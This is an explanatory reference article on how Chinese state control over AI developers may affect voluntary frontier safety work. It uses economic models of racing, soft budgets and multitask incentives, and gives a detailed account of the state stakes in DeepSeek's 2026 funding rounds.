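# State control of AI developers and its effect on voluntary safety practice

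## State control and voluntary safety practice: what the terms cover

Governments everywhere influence the companies that build artificial intelligence, but by very different means. In China the state can take shares in a developer, place Communist Party units inside it, set targets for its industry and decide whether its model may be released to the public. American developers answer mainly to investors, customers, staff and courts. In both countries, some developers also do safety work that no law requires, such as testing whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, or withholding a model because of the results. The question is whether state control makes developers more or less likely to do this voluntary work.

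Voluntary safety practice means testing, disclosure, safeguards or restraint that a developer undertakes beyond what law or regulators require. State control means the state's ability to direct a firm's decisions through ownership, party organisation, plans, approvals, contracts or informal instruction. In a centralised system, one authority holds most of these means of control and firms have little independent recourse against it. A market-based developer faces pressure mainly from investors, customers, staff, competitors and courts, but also from governments. ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* describes the White House as having created a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime" for the most capable American models.

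Many arguments about AI policy assume an answer to the question. Thompson (2026), in *How China Thinks About AI*, says he often hears that America must slow down before it builds a machine that escapes human control, but that it can't slow down unless China does, and China won't, so America can't. Many of the people who gave him some version of this argument began by saying that they were not China experts. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American developer Anthropic, has warned that if democracies slow by more than their lead, "(unpaced) CCP-associated projects will pull ahead" (the CCP is the Chinese Communist Party). Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, quotes that line and argues that many popular beliefs about China's advantages in AI are ill-informed. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* also disputes the "common intuition" that China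 would continue at much the same rate, arguing that Chinese labs learn a great deal from American models.

"China won't slow down" can mean that Beijing would not order a slowdown, or that Chinese firms would not hold back without an order. Evidence about Beijing is easy to find, but the evidence cited here does not show what Chinese companies test before they release a model. In September 2026 the state-owned China Daily dismissed the American executives' call for a slower pace as a ploy to preserve American dominance, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. On the same day a Chinese standards body published a framework warning of "recursive self-improvement", in which AI systems help to build better AI systems, the same danger the executives had cited. *What Does China Think About an AI Slowdown?* (Zhuang, 2026) finds that Chinese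 technical and policy circles are sceptical of a slowdown but do not reject it, much as in the United States.

If a state uses its power to stop releases to make developers more careful, their compliance is not voluntary practice. Instructions can even reduce voluntary practice, an effect economists call crowding out, in which voluntary effort falls after someone introduces a requirement or reward for a related task. For example, a developer that spends its safety budget on tests requested by officials may run fewer other tests.

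### What a frontier safety framework contains

Much voluntary work on severe risks depends on frontier safety frameworks, which are developers' published policies on which dangerous capabilities they test for and what they will do if a model has them ("frontier" refers to the most capable models of the day). In *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, Zhang, Kodama and colleagues (2026) trace such frameworks to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of September 2023 and describe their parts.

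A voluntary safety framework starts from threats, usually help with biological, chemical or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, and loss of human control over the model. For each threat, the developer sets a threshold, a level of ability at which the model would pose a severe risk without safeguards. The developer then runs dangerous-capability evaluations, which check whether the model could help cause severe harm. These can be exam questions on dangerous knowledge, long tasks that the model must carry out by itself, or "uplift" studies, which measure how much better people do at a hazardous task with the model than without it. The last part is the response, which can be stronger filters on the model's inputs and outputs, tighter security around its parameters, restricted access, or no release at all.

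The policy analyst Holden Karnofsky summarized this as an "if-then commitment", according to Zhang and colleagues, meaning that if a model has capability X, mitigation Y must be in place. Anthropic applied such a commitment when it launched Claude Opus 4 in May 2025. It could not clearly rule out that the model had reached the relevant threshold, so it switched on stronger protections against theft of the model and against prompts designed to bypass its safeguards. A firm writes the rule beforehand so that it chooses its response before it has a finished product and a launch date.

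China also has a document of this type. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a social enterprise, published a framework with "yellow lines" that call for extra protection and "red lines" that can trigger limits on further development or release. They offered it as a model for developers, so it binds only the companies that adopt it.

The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counted twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, and noted that a few jurisdictions were starting to turn such practices into law. Whether a framework counts as voluntary therefore depends on the date and the jurisdiction. California's Senate Bill 53 has required large frontier developers to publish and follow a framework since 1 January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act adds a similar duty from January 2027. A framework that an American firm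 published voluntarily in 2024 may thus be at least partly compliance in 2026. Chinese law requires no such framework, so a Chinese firm that published one would still be going beyond its legal duties.

### Content control, legal compliance and work on severe risks

Three activities are called AI safety in China, and people often confuse them. Content control keeps a model from producing material the authorities object to. Legal compliance is everything a developer must do to operate lawfully, and content control is a large part of it. Voluntary work on severe risks is what a firm does about weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control when the law doesn't require it to.

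China's rules for launching a chatbot show how state control and safety practice overlap. Under a procedure called registration, a developer tests and documents a public generative AI service and files it with the internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, before launch. The national standard behind registration names 31 risks and calls for a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, updated at least monthly. According to China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025), violations of "core socialist values" come first on the list, and one set of sample questions tests whether a model treats the democratisation of Taiwan as a threat to national unity. Other items, such as discrimination, commercial fairness and the reliability of the service, would be familiar in any country. *National Standard of the People's Republic of China*, a translation of the draft by CSET, a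 research centre at Georgetown University, says the draft addresses some cybersecurity concerns but deals mainly with content the Party finds objectionable. According to CSET, the final version says much more about matters such as personal data in training sets.

A Chinese developer can run and document thousands of tests without checking whether its model would help a novice grow a pathogen. It can also test for dangerous capabilities without publishing the results. Zhang and colleagues note that DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and offensive cyber skills but did not publish the evaluations. Shared vocabulary adds to the confusion because the same term can mean different things. "Red-teaming" in the Chinese standard means putting questions to a model to check whether its answers are acceptable, whereas in a frontier safety framework it usually means attacking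 the model's safeguards to find out what harm they fail to prevent.

The Chinese word *anquan* adds to the confusion because it means both "safety" and "security". In *China's Views on AI Safety Are Changing—Quickly*, Sheehan (2024) explains that it can refer to the extreme risks associated with "AI safety" in English, to a model's cybersecurity, or to the policing of politically sensitive content. He writes "safety/security" where the context leaves the meaning unclear. In a July 2024 policy document, the Party called for a system to oversee AI *anquan*. Sheehan concludes that it meant large-scale threats to the public, because the clause appears in a passage on disaster prevention, food and drug safety and biosecurity, while a separate section covers AI-generated content. An older slogan, that AI should be "safe/secure, reliable and controllable", seems to have been mostly about national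 security and China's sovereign control of the technology.

Observers still disagree about how far the meaning of "safety" has shifted. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) collects accounts of that year's World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai. In it, Alvin Wang Graylin writes that leading labs treat safety as a compliance obligation, and that contacts close to the regulators define it as security and information control. Paul Triolo describes a fast-growing safety community and calls Xi Jinping's remarks on AI safety "groundbreaking". Part of the disagreement arises because Graylin was describing companies and regulators, while Triolo was mostly describing research institutes, so both can be right. The most useful way to check what a particular document means by safety is to look at what makes a model fail its test. If a model fails for saying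 the wrong thing about Taiwan, the test is content control, whatever its title.

### The channels of control and the developers

The Chinese state influences AI developers in several ways at once. It supplies capital, sometimes through a special management share (or golden share). This is a small stake, often about 1%, that carries rights such as a board seat or a veto. The state also works through party organisations, which are Communist Party units inside companies. National plans set targets for officials. Carnegie Endowment (2025) reports that after the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025, China's leaders urged local governments to speed up AI deployment and invited leading AI figures to high-level Party meetings. Regulators control registration, and state bodies buy AI services and can provide computing power. Officials also exert influence informally, for example by calling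 in company executives. The state also uses state-convened pledges, which are commitments that are voluntary in law but drafted or organised by a body under government direction. A national champion is a firm that the state favours with capital, contracts, computing power or protection because its success serves national aims. Such a firm may come to expect the state to cover its losses, which gives it less reason to avoid them. Economists call this a soft budget constraint.

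How much of this applies depends on the firm. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025) describes a wide range of actors behind China's open-weight models (models whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify) and concludes that government support contributed substantially to the models' success but was not the only cause. Nine companies and the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory matter most for the comparison with American developers.

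| Developer (main models) | Owners | Main customers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Public shareholders; listed in New York and Hong Kong | Cloud clients, merchants and shoppers |
| ByteDance (Doubao) | Founders, staff and international investors | App users and advertisers |
| Tencent (Hunyuan) | Public shareholders; listed in Hong Kong | WeChat users, gamers, advertisers, cloud clients |
| Baidu (Ernie) | Public shareholders; listed in New York and Hong Kong | Search users, advertisers, cloud clients |
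| DeepSeek | Its founder and, in part, the state | Developers and chatbot users worldwide; no conventional business model |
| Moonshot (Kimi) | Founders, venture investors and Alibaba | Chatbot subscribers and software developers |
| Zhipu, or Z.ai (GLM) | Public shareholders; listed in Hong Kong | Businesses, public bodies and software developers |
| MiniMax | Public shareholders; listed in Hong Kong | Users of its consumer apps, many of them abroad |
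| StepFun (Step) | Founders, venture investors, Tencent and Shanghai state funds | Device makers and other businesses |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory (InternLM) | Government-supported research institution | Researchers and model developers |

The broad ownership of five of these companies is known from their stock-exchange listings. For the rest, funding announcements name investors but seldom give full shareholdings. Shareholdings also don't show who makes the decisions. A state fund with a small stake may be passive, and a listed company with no state shareholder still needs the regulator's consent to launch. DeepSeek is the clearest case of a private firm becoming a national champion. Graylin and colleagues describe it as partly state-owned and say its valuation rests on its brand and the expectation that the state will underwrite its long-term success.

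Graylin found that text models earn little inside China and that a growing share of Chinese labs' revenue comes from abroad. He also found that central and local governments want equity in start-ups, but firms with international plans often resist because state ownership can become a liability in foreign markets. A Chinese developer can therefore face conflicting pressures from customers and the state, and either may affect its safety practice.

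### Why a gap between the countries does not isolate state control

American developers publish more about severe risks than Chinese ones do. Zhang and colleagues report that Concordia AI found only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results of risk evaluations. State control could explain this gap, but so could at least four other differences between the two countries, and comparing only two countries cannot separate their effects.

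A shortage of computing power may partly explain why Chinese labs do less voluntary safety work. ChinaTalk cites an estimate that the top American labs have access to roughly sixteen times as much computing power as Chinese labs, counting what the Chinese labs rent overseas. Safety tests and experiments need the same chips that labs use to train models and serve paying customers, and several people told Graylin that a lab short of resources is more likely to cut corners. Those people also want Washington to lift its chip restrictions, so they have an interest in making this argument, but it isn't absurd. A shortage cannot explain the absence of measures that need hardly any chips, such as publishing a policy.

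Distance from the frontier also matters. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, according to the Epoch AI research group's estimate, which ChinaTalk uses. A follower has less reason to test for a danger that its models may not yet pose, and it can watch what happens when the leader releases first. If this explanation is right, Chinese equivalents of Anthropic's first framework should have appeared roughly seven months after it, in April 2024, or soon after. Zhipu and MiniMax promised to publish frameworks at an international summit in Seoul in May 2024, but Zhang and colleagues found in 2026 that neither had. (Eight of the summit's twenty signatories missed the same promise, so the failure is not unique to China.) The lag in months may also be the wrong measure. Chan (2026) reports in *China is scared of AI* that Chinese companies think runaway self-improvement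 is still a long way off, and a firm that believes this will see little urgency however close its models are to the frontier.

Open release changes which safeguards are possible. A company that serves a model from its own computers can filter requests, watch for misuse and withdraw access. Once the parameters are public, anyone can run a copy without those protections, so safety depends almost entirely on the decision to release. Chinese labs favour open-weight models more than the leading American labs do, and their managers told Graylin that they faced no government pressure to keep their models closed. Legal requirements also differ. American state laws now require some disclosures that are voluntary for Chinese firms, while Chinese law requires tests before launch that American firms can skip.

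Some of these differences are partly products of state control, so subtracting them all does not leave a sound measure of its effect. Registration law is itself a channel of control. State support has helped open-weight development, so comparing only open-weight developers removes any effect that control has through openness. The shortage of computing power is closer to an outside cause, since American export rules account for much of it, although the Chinese state can decide who gets the available chips.

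Comparing developers within China holds more factors constant. Chinese developers share one legal system and broadly similar limits on chips, but they differ in state ownership, party presence and dependence on state customers. If control matters, their safety practice should vary with it, or change when a firm's ties to the state change. But the state chooses which firms to form ties with, which can still confound the comparison. DeepSeek became partly state-owned after R1 had made it famous, and fame brings foreign scrutiny and more capable models, either of which could itself change how a company tests its models.

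## Why a firm does more than the law requires, and how state control changes the reasons

When a state takes a stake in an AI developer, as the Chinese state has in DeepSeek, several of the developer's reasons for being careful can change at once, some weakening and others growing stronger. The firm may worry less about customers and running out of money, and more about officials and embarrassing its backers. Whether it does more or less safety work as a result depends on the size of each change.

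Economists have studied this kind of restraint mostly in pollution control, where some firms cut emissions more than the law requires. Innes and Sam (2008) list motives proposed in earlier work. A firm may want to discourage environmental groups from lobbying for stricter standards, or to bring on stricter standards that hurt its rivals more. It may also want to avoid future liability or a boycott, or to get fewer inspections. An AI developer has equivalents of nearly all of these motives. It also has a strong reason to do less, since a rival may release first while the developer is still testing.

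### A model of the choice

The model below is this reference's own illustration, and its numbers are invented. A firm picks an amount of safety effort, s, on top of what the law requires. It picks the s that maximises

(m + (1 − b)A + t + p − r)s − cs²/2

The bracket is what the firm gains, on balance, from each unit of effort, and cs²/2 is what the effort costs. Each further unit costs more than the last, because a firm does the easy tests first. At effort s, a little more effort costs cs per unit, so the firm keeps going until cs equals the bracket. That gives

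s* = (m + (1 − b)A + t + p − r) / c

or zero if the bracket is negative.

| Term | Meaning | Market-based firm | National champion | Champion that fears punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | Reward from customers, investors and staff | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A | Accident losses avoided per unit of effort | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| b | Share of losses the state absorbs | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| t | Gain from forestalling regulation | 1 | 0 | 0 |
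| p | Political penalty avoided | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| r | Cost of delay in a race | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| c | Rate at which effort becomes costlier | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| s* | Effort chosen | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The market-based firm chooses 2 + 4 + 1 + 0 − 4 = 3. The champion chooses 1 + 2 + 0 + 0 − 2 = 1. A calmer race adds 2 to the champion's effort, but weaker customer pressure subtracts 1, the expectation of rescue subtracts 2, and having no law to forestall subtracts 1. If officials would punish the champion for an accident, raising p to 3, it chooses 4 and is the most careful of the three. With a penalty of 2, the champion would match the market-based firm's effort.

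The race term matters as much. Suppose officials tell the champion to catch up with a foreign rival, and r goes back up to 4. Without a penalty, the champion now does nothing, and even with p at 3 it chooses only 2, less than the market-based firm. So state control can make a firm more or less careful, depending on the values of these terms.

The penalty p belongs in the model only where officials punish bad outcomes and leave the firm to decide how to prevent them. If officials prescribe the tests, running them is compliance rather than voluntary practice. The term A is the firm's own loss, which can be much smaller than the harm. A company can't lose more than it is worth, so even a firm that expects no rescue has too little reason to prevent an accident that would do damage exceeding its worth.

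### Acting early to keep a law away

The term t rests on a theory of self-regulation under threat of law. In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000) observe that consumers who want a law must bear the cost of entering politics to get it. Firms can therefore avoid the law by voluntarily providing enough protection that the law's remaining benefit is less than that cost. Suppose a law would be worth 10 to consumers and would cost them 4 to win. If firms voluntarily provide protection worth a little over 6, roughly 60% of the law's value, the law would add less than 4 and consumers would have no reason to pursue it.

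On the same invented numbers, if a campaign would cost consumers 12, they pose no threat and the firms need do nothing. If it would cost them 1, the firms must provide 9. Easier campaigning therefore produces more voluntary effort, at least until preventing the law costs firms more than obeying it would. Maxwell and colleagues tested this on American environmental politics, using membership of conservation groups to measure the threat. Where membership grew, firms released fewer toxic chemicals. But places where more people join conservation groups probably also have more customers and employees who dislike pollution, so some of the effect may be due to m.

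The theory applies only where people outside government and industry could plausibly get a law passed. In a centralised system they mostly can't, which is why the champion in the example has a t of zero. But the state can regulate whenever it likes, so a firm might still volunteer measures in the hope that the regulator will leave it alone. No court or legislature would hold the regulator to that bargain, but a firm with good access to officials may trust an informal understanding, and its t could then be above zero.

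Government sponsorship of a voluntary scheme doesn't guarantee that firms face a threat of legislation, either. Lyon (2000), in *Self-Regulation, Taxation and Public Voluntary Environmental Agreements*, examines schemes in which a government offers publicity and modest technical help to firms that reach environmental goals. Earlier work had treated these schemes as a cheap way to pre-empt clumsy regulation. Lyon shows that they may instead be weak tools that governments use when political opposition rules out a tax. A firm that signs such an agreement may have concluded that no law is coming, in which case the agreement gives it little reason to do more than sign.

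### Losses that someone else pays

The term b represents the soft budget constraint, a concept from the Hungarian economist János Kornai. *The Soft Budget Constraint* (Kornai, 1986) lists subsidies, tax exemptions and easy credit among the ways a state can cover a firm's excess spending. The more likely the firm thinks a rescue is, the softer the constraint. A b of 0.5 could therefore describe a firm that is certain the state will cover half its losses, or one that sees an even chance that the state will cover all of them.

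Kornai wrote about inefficiency and firms that stop responding to prices, so applying his idea to accidents extends it. The extension works only for the part of A that money can repair. A state can replace lost revenue or pay compensation, but it can't restore foreign customers' trust or serve an executive's prison sentence.

Officials may also have reasons of their own to keep paying. Guriev argues in *Soft budget constraints and state capitalism* that bureaucrats who supervise failing state-owned enterprises prefer to keep them running and gamble on a recovery, because privatising them would mean acknowledging both the loss and the bureaucrats' own failure. An official who had championed an AI developer would have a similar reason to describe a serious accident as minor. This personal interest would then lower p as well as raise b. Guriev writes about state-owned enterprises, though, and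 most leading Chinese developers are private. The effect should be strongest where the state holds a large stake or where senior officials have praised the firm in public.

Market-based firms can have soft budgets too. In *The soft budget constraint*, Kornai (2014) argues that soft budgets appear in many kinds of organisation and that the concept should not be confined to rescues of loss-making socialist firms. An American developer with large defence contracts might reasonably expect help in a crisis. In the example, a b of only 0.25 would reduce the market-based firm's effort from 3 to 2.

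### When officials can measure only some of the work

So far the model treats safety effort as a single thing, but officials can observe some kinds much better than others. Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, study an employer who wants several tasks done and can measure only some of them. They use the example of paying teachers by their students' test scores. Critics expected teachers to spend more time on the basic skills tested and less on curiosity, creative thinking and good writing.

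Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a homeowner who hires a builder and can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy or attention to detail. They prove that, among contracts in which pay is a linear function of measured performance, the efficient one includes no bonus for punctuality, even if the builder doesn't mind financial risk. Any bonus would lead the builder to put all his effort into finishing on time. With a fixed fee, he has no reason to favour either task and will divide his time as the homeowner asks.

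This depends on three strong assumptions. The builder minds only how much he works in total, so any time he spends on one task comes out of the other. A job done with no attention to detail is worth nothing to the homeowner. And the builder is willing to do some work without a bonus, which makes the fixed fee workable.

Crowding out can be extreme, as the champion from the table shows. Without penalties, it did one unit of safety work; suppose all of it was on severe risks. Officials now start to judge the firm by its results on content tests, and each unit of content work avoids a penalty worth 3. If both tasks need the same few engineers, so that costs depend on total effort, the firm does three units of content work and none on severe risks. Its total effort triples, but it stops evaluating dangerous capabilities.

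If the firm has separate teams with separate budgets, it does three units of content work and keeps its one unit on severe risks. The content work can even make the work on severe risks easier. Holmstrom and Milgrom show that rewarding a measured task becomes more attractive when doing it makes an unmeasured task easier. A developer that builds an automated system to ask a model thousands of questions for registration could also use it to ask about pathogens with little extra work. Such a system would help less with a long test of whether the model can carry out a cyberattack by itself. Crowding out is therefore more likely at a small laboratory with one overworked safety team than at Alibaba or Tencent, and more likely for expensive evaluations than for cheap ones.

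The theory also gives one argument for state control. An employer who can't measure a task can still encourage it by making the alternatives less rewarding. As Holmstrom and Milgrom put it, "Constraints are substitutes for performance incentives". Officials who couldn't tell a good biological evaluation from a bad one could still limit how often a developer launches new models, or stop tying grants to benchmark scores. Market-based developers have a multitask problem too, because investors can measure growth far more easily than safety. A state laboratory on a fixed grant might therefore have more room for unmeasured safety work than a start-up whose investors watch its user numbers every month.

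### What a race does to safety

Most formal work on AI safety incentives concerns the term r. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams racing to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a skill level and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its skill minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. If the winner's safety level is 0.7, its AI has a 70% chance of working and a 30% chance of causing a disaster. The teams' "enmity", e, ranges from 0, if they don't care who succeeds, to 1, if they consider a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

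When no team knows how skilled anyone is, including itself, each chooses a safety level of μ/(en), or complete safety if μ is larger than en. Here n is the number of teams, e is their enmity toward each other, and μ is the range of skill, which measures how much skill matters compared with taking risks. With μ and e both equal to 1, five teams choose a safety level of 0.2 and the chance of disaster is 80%. Two teams choose 0.5, or complete safety if they halve their enmity.

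A government might improve safety a great deal by merging its developers or making them share their gains, but enmity may rise as the number of teams falls. Five companies with a mild enmity of 0.4 choose a safety level of 0.5. If governments take over and leave two national projects that each regard the other's success as a disaster, the safety level is still 0.5. The model also has only one round and one winner, and it assumes that each increase in safety reduces speed by a fixed amount. Real developers release AI systems repeatedly and can change course after seeing what happens.

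Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, estimates what a common speed limit could achieve. The model covers the period from the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering to one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, three racing labs put half their computing power into making models more capable and finish this period in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule that maximised their joint payoff would lengthen the period to 69 months and cut the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the rule could add no more than 12 months, the chance would be 47%.

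The labs race because each bears only part of the danger that its speed creates, while a head start improves its own chance of winning the commercial prize. Under the common rule, another month of delay is worthwhile if it reduces the cumulative hazard by at least 0.0025. A racing lab finds the same delay worthwhile only if the reduction is at least about 0.083, some 33 times as much. Most of the difference comes from the contest for the prize. One lab that adopts the slow pace alone achieves much less than a rule for all of them, because its rivals slow down only partly.

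Requiring more safety work without limiting speed also has a limited effect. In Gan's model, when every lab must spend 25% of its computing power on safety instead of 5%, the labs raise their capability research from 50% to 75%, and the chance of catastrophe falls only to 53.6%. Gan therefore expects little slowing from the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six American AI and chip companies signed in September 2026. The accord covers safety controls and audits but has no penalties or limit on speed, so it also looks rather like the weak agreements Lyon described.

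None of these figures is a forecast. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, and Gan set the strength of the contest so that the labs would choose to put half of their computing power into research. In the model, delay helps only because safety research progresses in the meantime. Without that progress, the labs would not slow down, whether they were racing or following the common rule. The model also leaves out foreign rivals, a serious omission for any government that controls only its own developers.

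Openness could reduce the pressure to race without a government order. If every lab published its capability findings immediately, no lab could get ahead, and in Gan's model all of them would slow to the coordinated pace. Chinese developers' preference for open-weight models may reduce the pressure slightly. But published parameters don't reveal everything about how a developer trained a model, developers release models after a delay, and foreign competitors can use the models too.

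Firms may also be able to hold back without a government. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two profit-maximising firms that can speed up, slow down or pause at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a fixed rate, and a disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the leading model gets ahead of that knowledge. Suppose racing at full speed would increase both firms' profits by 20% a year, and safety knowledge advances at half the firms' full speed. Keeping pace with safety knowledge gives up 10 percentage points of growth, so the firms do better by pacing together only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least 10% a year. When the risk is low, the firms race. At intermediate levels, either racing or pacing can sustain itself, and when the risk is high, only pacing can.

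The racing firms in Fudenberg and Koh hold back because they would lose everything in a disaster. A national champion with a soft budget, one that expected the state to restore its profits afterwards, would have less to lose and would slow down only if the risk were larger.

The two models give different results on secrecy. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, with two teams and the same values as before (μ and e both 1), the chance of disaster rises from 50% when nobody knows anyone's skill to about 67% when everyone knows everyone's, because a leader with a close rival skimps on safety. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, hidden capabilities make pacing harder to sustain, since a firm can build up a lead before its rival notices and responds. The results differ because the teams in the older model choose their safety level once, while the firms in the newer one can react to each other. Developers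 that release several AI systems a year are more like the firms in the newer model, so state secrecy about their capabilities would probably make restraint harder.

### The case for central control

A market-based firm that delays a dangerous model may lose customers to a firm that doesn't. Even if its managers are sincere, its care depends partly on how careful its rivals are. Anthropic's 2026 change to its pause commitment shows how hard it is to promise restraint regardless of what competitors do. A state with authority over every developer in the country can make them all wait, which removes the part of r that comes from domestic competition. If Gan's model is even roughly right about the difference between one lab's restraint and a common rule, this is a bigger advantage than anything a single conscientious firm can offer.

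A state can also punish negligence in ways that courts can't. A court can take only as much money as a company has, while officials in a centralised system can end an executive's career or close a business without years of litigation. When an accident causes harm far greater than the firm's assets, such personal penalties might encourage care more than civil liability does.

All of this depends on the state wanting caution. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) warns that officials in a race between states could tolerate "a double-digit risk of losing control" if falling behind seemed unacceptable. A government willing to accept that risk would use its authority to speed developers up. Central control makes a domestic race easier to stop, but it removes the chance that some developers will be more cautious than the government.

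### The case against it

Several of the pressures in the model depend on people whom neither the firm nor the state controls. Customers can punish an unsafe product only if someone tells them about it, and a law becomes a threat only if somebody can campaign for it. Independent researchers, journalists and departing employees supply much of the information that customers and campaigners need, so a state that silences them lowers both m and t. Its own officials also lose a way of finding out what firms are doing.

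Punishment then works less well, because officials can penalise only the failures they hear about. A firm can protect itself by preventing accidents or by hiding them. In the example, the threat of punishment added 3 to the champion's effort. If the firm can hide four failures out of five, the expected penalty falls to 0.6 and its effort drops from 4 to 1.6. Officials could make the penalty five times as harsh to compensate, but the firm would then also gain five times as much from each successful cover-up. A local official who would share the blame has a strong reason to help hide failures. Chinese coal mining, which has long had official accident targets, is one place to look for such concealment.

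The contrast with market-based firms is one of degree, because they too hide problems to protect trade secrets or to avoid lawsuits and large damages awards. China's government also cannot silence every critic of a Chinese developer. Foreign researchers can download an open-weight model and test it without permission, and developers that earn much of their revenue abroad have to care what those researchers find. The case against state control is therefore strongest for closed models that a firm sells mainly to domestic public bodies.

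### What each side should expect to find

Some evidence fits both cases. Both sides expect Chinese developers to do a lot of content testing, since officials require and measure it. A shortage of published evaluations also fits both, because a firm that fears punishment might test its models carefully and keep the results to itself. Differences between developers and changes over time would be more useful evidence.

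If state control makes developers more careful:

- Firms with closer ties to the state should do more severe-risk work than other Chinese firms with equally capable models, including work that no official asked for.
- DeepSeek's testing and safeguards should have improved after the state took a stake, by more than those of rivals whose models and foreign profile grew at a similar rate.
- Developers should delay risky releases at about the same time, after a common signal from officials, while American firms hold back one by one and come under pressure to give up.
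- When officials punish one developer for a failure, the others should add safeguards of their own before anyone orders them to.

If it makes them less careful:

- Severe-risk work should be most common at firms that depend on foreign customers, and should decline as state money and public contracts replace them.
- New testing requirements should reduce other safety work, mainly at small developers where one team does everything.
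- Developers that expect a rescue should take more risks with releases than those that could go bankrupt.
- News of serious failures should come mostly from outsiders, such as foreign researchers who test open-weight models, and seldom from the developers or their regulators.

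## State capital, contracts and computing power

A state can support a developer by buying voting shares, awarding contracts or providing scarce computing power, and these give officials very different amounts of influence. A government fund became a DeepSeek shareholder in June 2026, but it bought a very small stake and the founder kept control. DeepSeek's safety work since then is therefore a weak test of whether state ownership makes developers more careful.

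### DeepSeek's first outside investors

For its first three years, DeepSeek refused outside money and relied on High-Flyer, the hedge fund of its founder, Liang Wenfeng. In 2026 it sought outside investment to pay for computing capacity and better staff benefits, according to *Chinese filing implies DeepSeek valuation of around $67b*, a Reuters report in AsiaOne. State investors at first expected a much larger role in the deal than they got. The government's main semiconductor fund held talks about leading the round, according to The Next Web's *China’s Big Fund is now leading the DeepSeek round*. A separate state vehicle, the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund, also planned to lead, but ended up investing about 1 billion yuan ($150 million), Mint reports, while Liang put in about 20 billion yuan.

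Most investors had to pay into a partnership that Liang manages instead of buying shares in DeepSeek. They got no votes and can't sell for five years, according to The Decoder's *DeepSeek takes outside money for the first time* (2026). But the national fund invested directly, kept its votes and was exempt from the five-year restriction. The Standard's *Chinas DeepSeek closes over US7 billion funding with unusual deal structure* noted that Reuters could not immediately verify these terms, but a Bloomberg report listed in Techmeme's *Sources* gives the same account of who can vote.

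Calculating the state's stake requires DeepSeek's value after the new investment (its "post-money" valuation), which the company has never announced. The best public evidence comes from Anhui Korrun, a luggage maker, which told the stock exchange that a fund it had invested in paid 2.9 billion yuan for an indirect 0.8265% of DeepSeek. That price implies a valuation of 350.88 billion yuan. Caixin's *DeepSeek Reaches $52 Billion Valuation in Round Backed by Tencent, CATL* (2026) treats this as a post-money figure, although the filing doesn't say whether the fund bought new or existing shares. A source quoted in Jiang's *How DeepSeek’s landmark funding cements founder’s grip amid heated AI rivalry* (2026) put the post-money valuation at about 400 billion yuan.

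At the first valuation, 1 billion yuan bought about 0.28% of the company, and at the second, 0.25%. Other state investors may have joined unnoticed, but they couldn't have contributed much. World Journal's *DeepSeek完成首輪融資 傳獲超過500億人民幣* lists contributions totalling 45 billion yuan, out of a round worth about 51 billion. Even if the state had supplied all of the remaining 6 billion, it would have owned only about 2% of the company.

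The fund's 0.28% of the votes can't block any decision, because Liang holds more than two-thirds, which under Chinese company law is enough even for major decisions such as changing the company's articles or increasing its capital. A direct shareholder also has a legal right to see the company's accounts and resolutions, which may be more useful to the fund than its vote. None of these reports mentions the fund having a board seat or veto, the kind of right that comes with a special management share.

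### The second round

DeepSeek began raising money again within weeks. The Information's *Behind DeepSeek’s $16 Billion Funding* reports that the new investors include some of China's most powerful state-backed institutions. Company records updated in November 2026 list several of them. According to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026), the investors in this round hold their stakes through a partnership that owns 17.3% of DeepSeek. The state-owned operator China Mobile and an arm of the broker CITIC Securities each supplied about 7.7% of the partnership's capital, and China Telecom also joined.

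State investors together supplied more than a fifth of the money, according to World Journal's *DeepSeek2輪融資新增31股東 新估值超6000億 再刷新中國AI業紀錄*. A fifth of the partnership's 17.3% stake is about 3.5% of DeepSeek. Adding the national fund's earlier stake, which shrank to about 0.24% when the company issued new shares, brings the state's total to about 3.7%.

| | First round | Second round |
|---|---|---|
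| New money | About 51 billion yuan | About 105.5 billion yuan |
| Value after the new money | About 351 billion yuan | 605 to 616 billion yuan |
| Known state money | About 1 billion yuan | At least 21 billion yuan |
| Stake that this money bought | 0.28% | About 3.5% |
| Total state stake after the round | 0.28% | About 3.7% |
| Votes for state investors | Yes, for the national fund | Mostly none |

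The choice of valuation hardly affects the result. The Standard's *DeepSeek doubles funding round to 100bn yuan as valuation holds steady* (2026) puts DeepSeek's value at about 500 billion yuan before the new money. Adding the new 105.5 billion brings it to 605.5 billion, and the increase in DeepSeek's registered capital implies nearly the same figure. Yicai Global's figure is 615.5 billion.

The state's share of the money matters more, because "more than a fifth" is only a minimum. If the true share were 30%, the total stake would be about 5.4%. The total also depends on whether CITIC Securities counts as a state investor. It is a listed company whose largest shareholder is a state-owned group, and excluding it would lower the total by about 1.3 percentage points.

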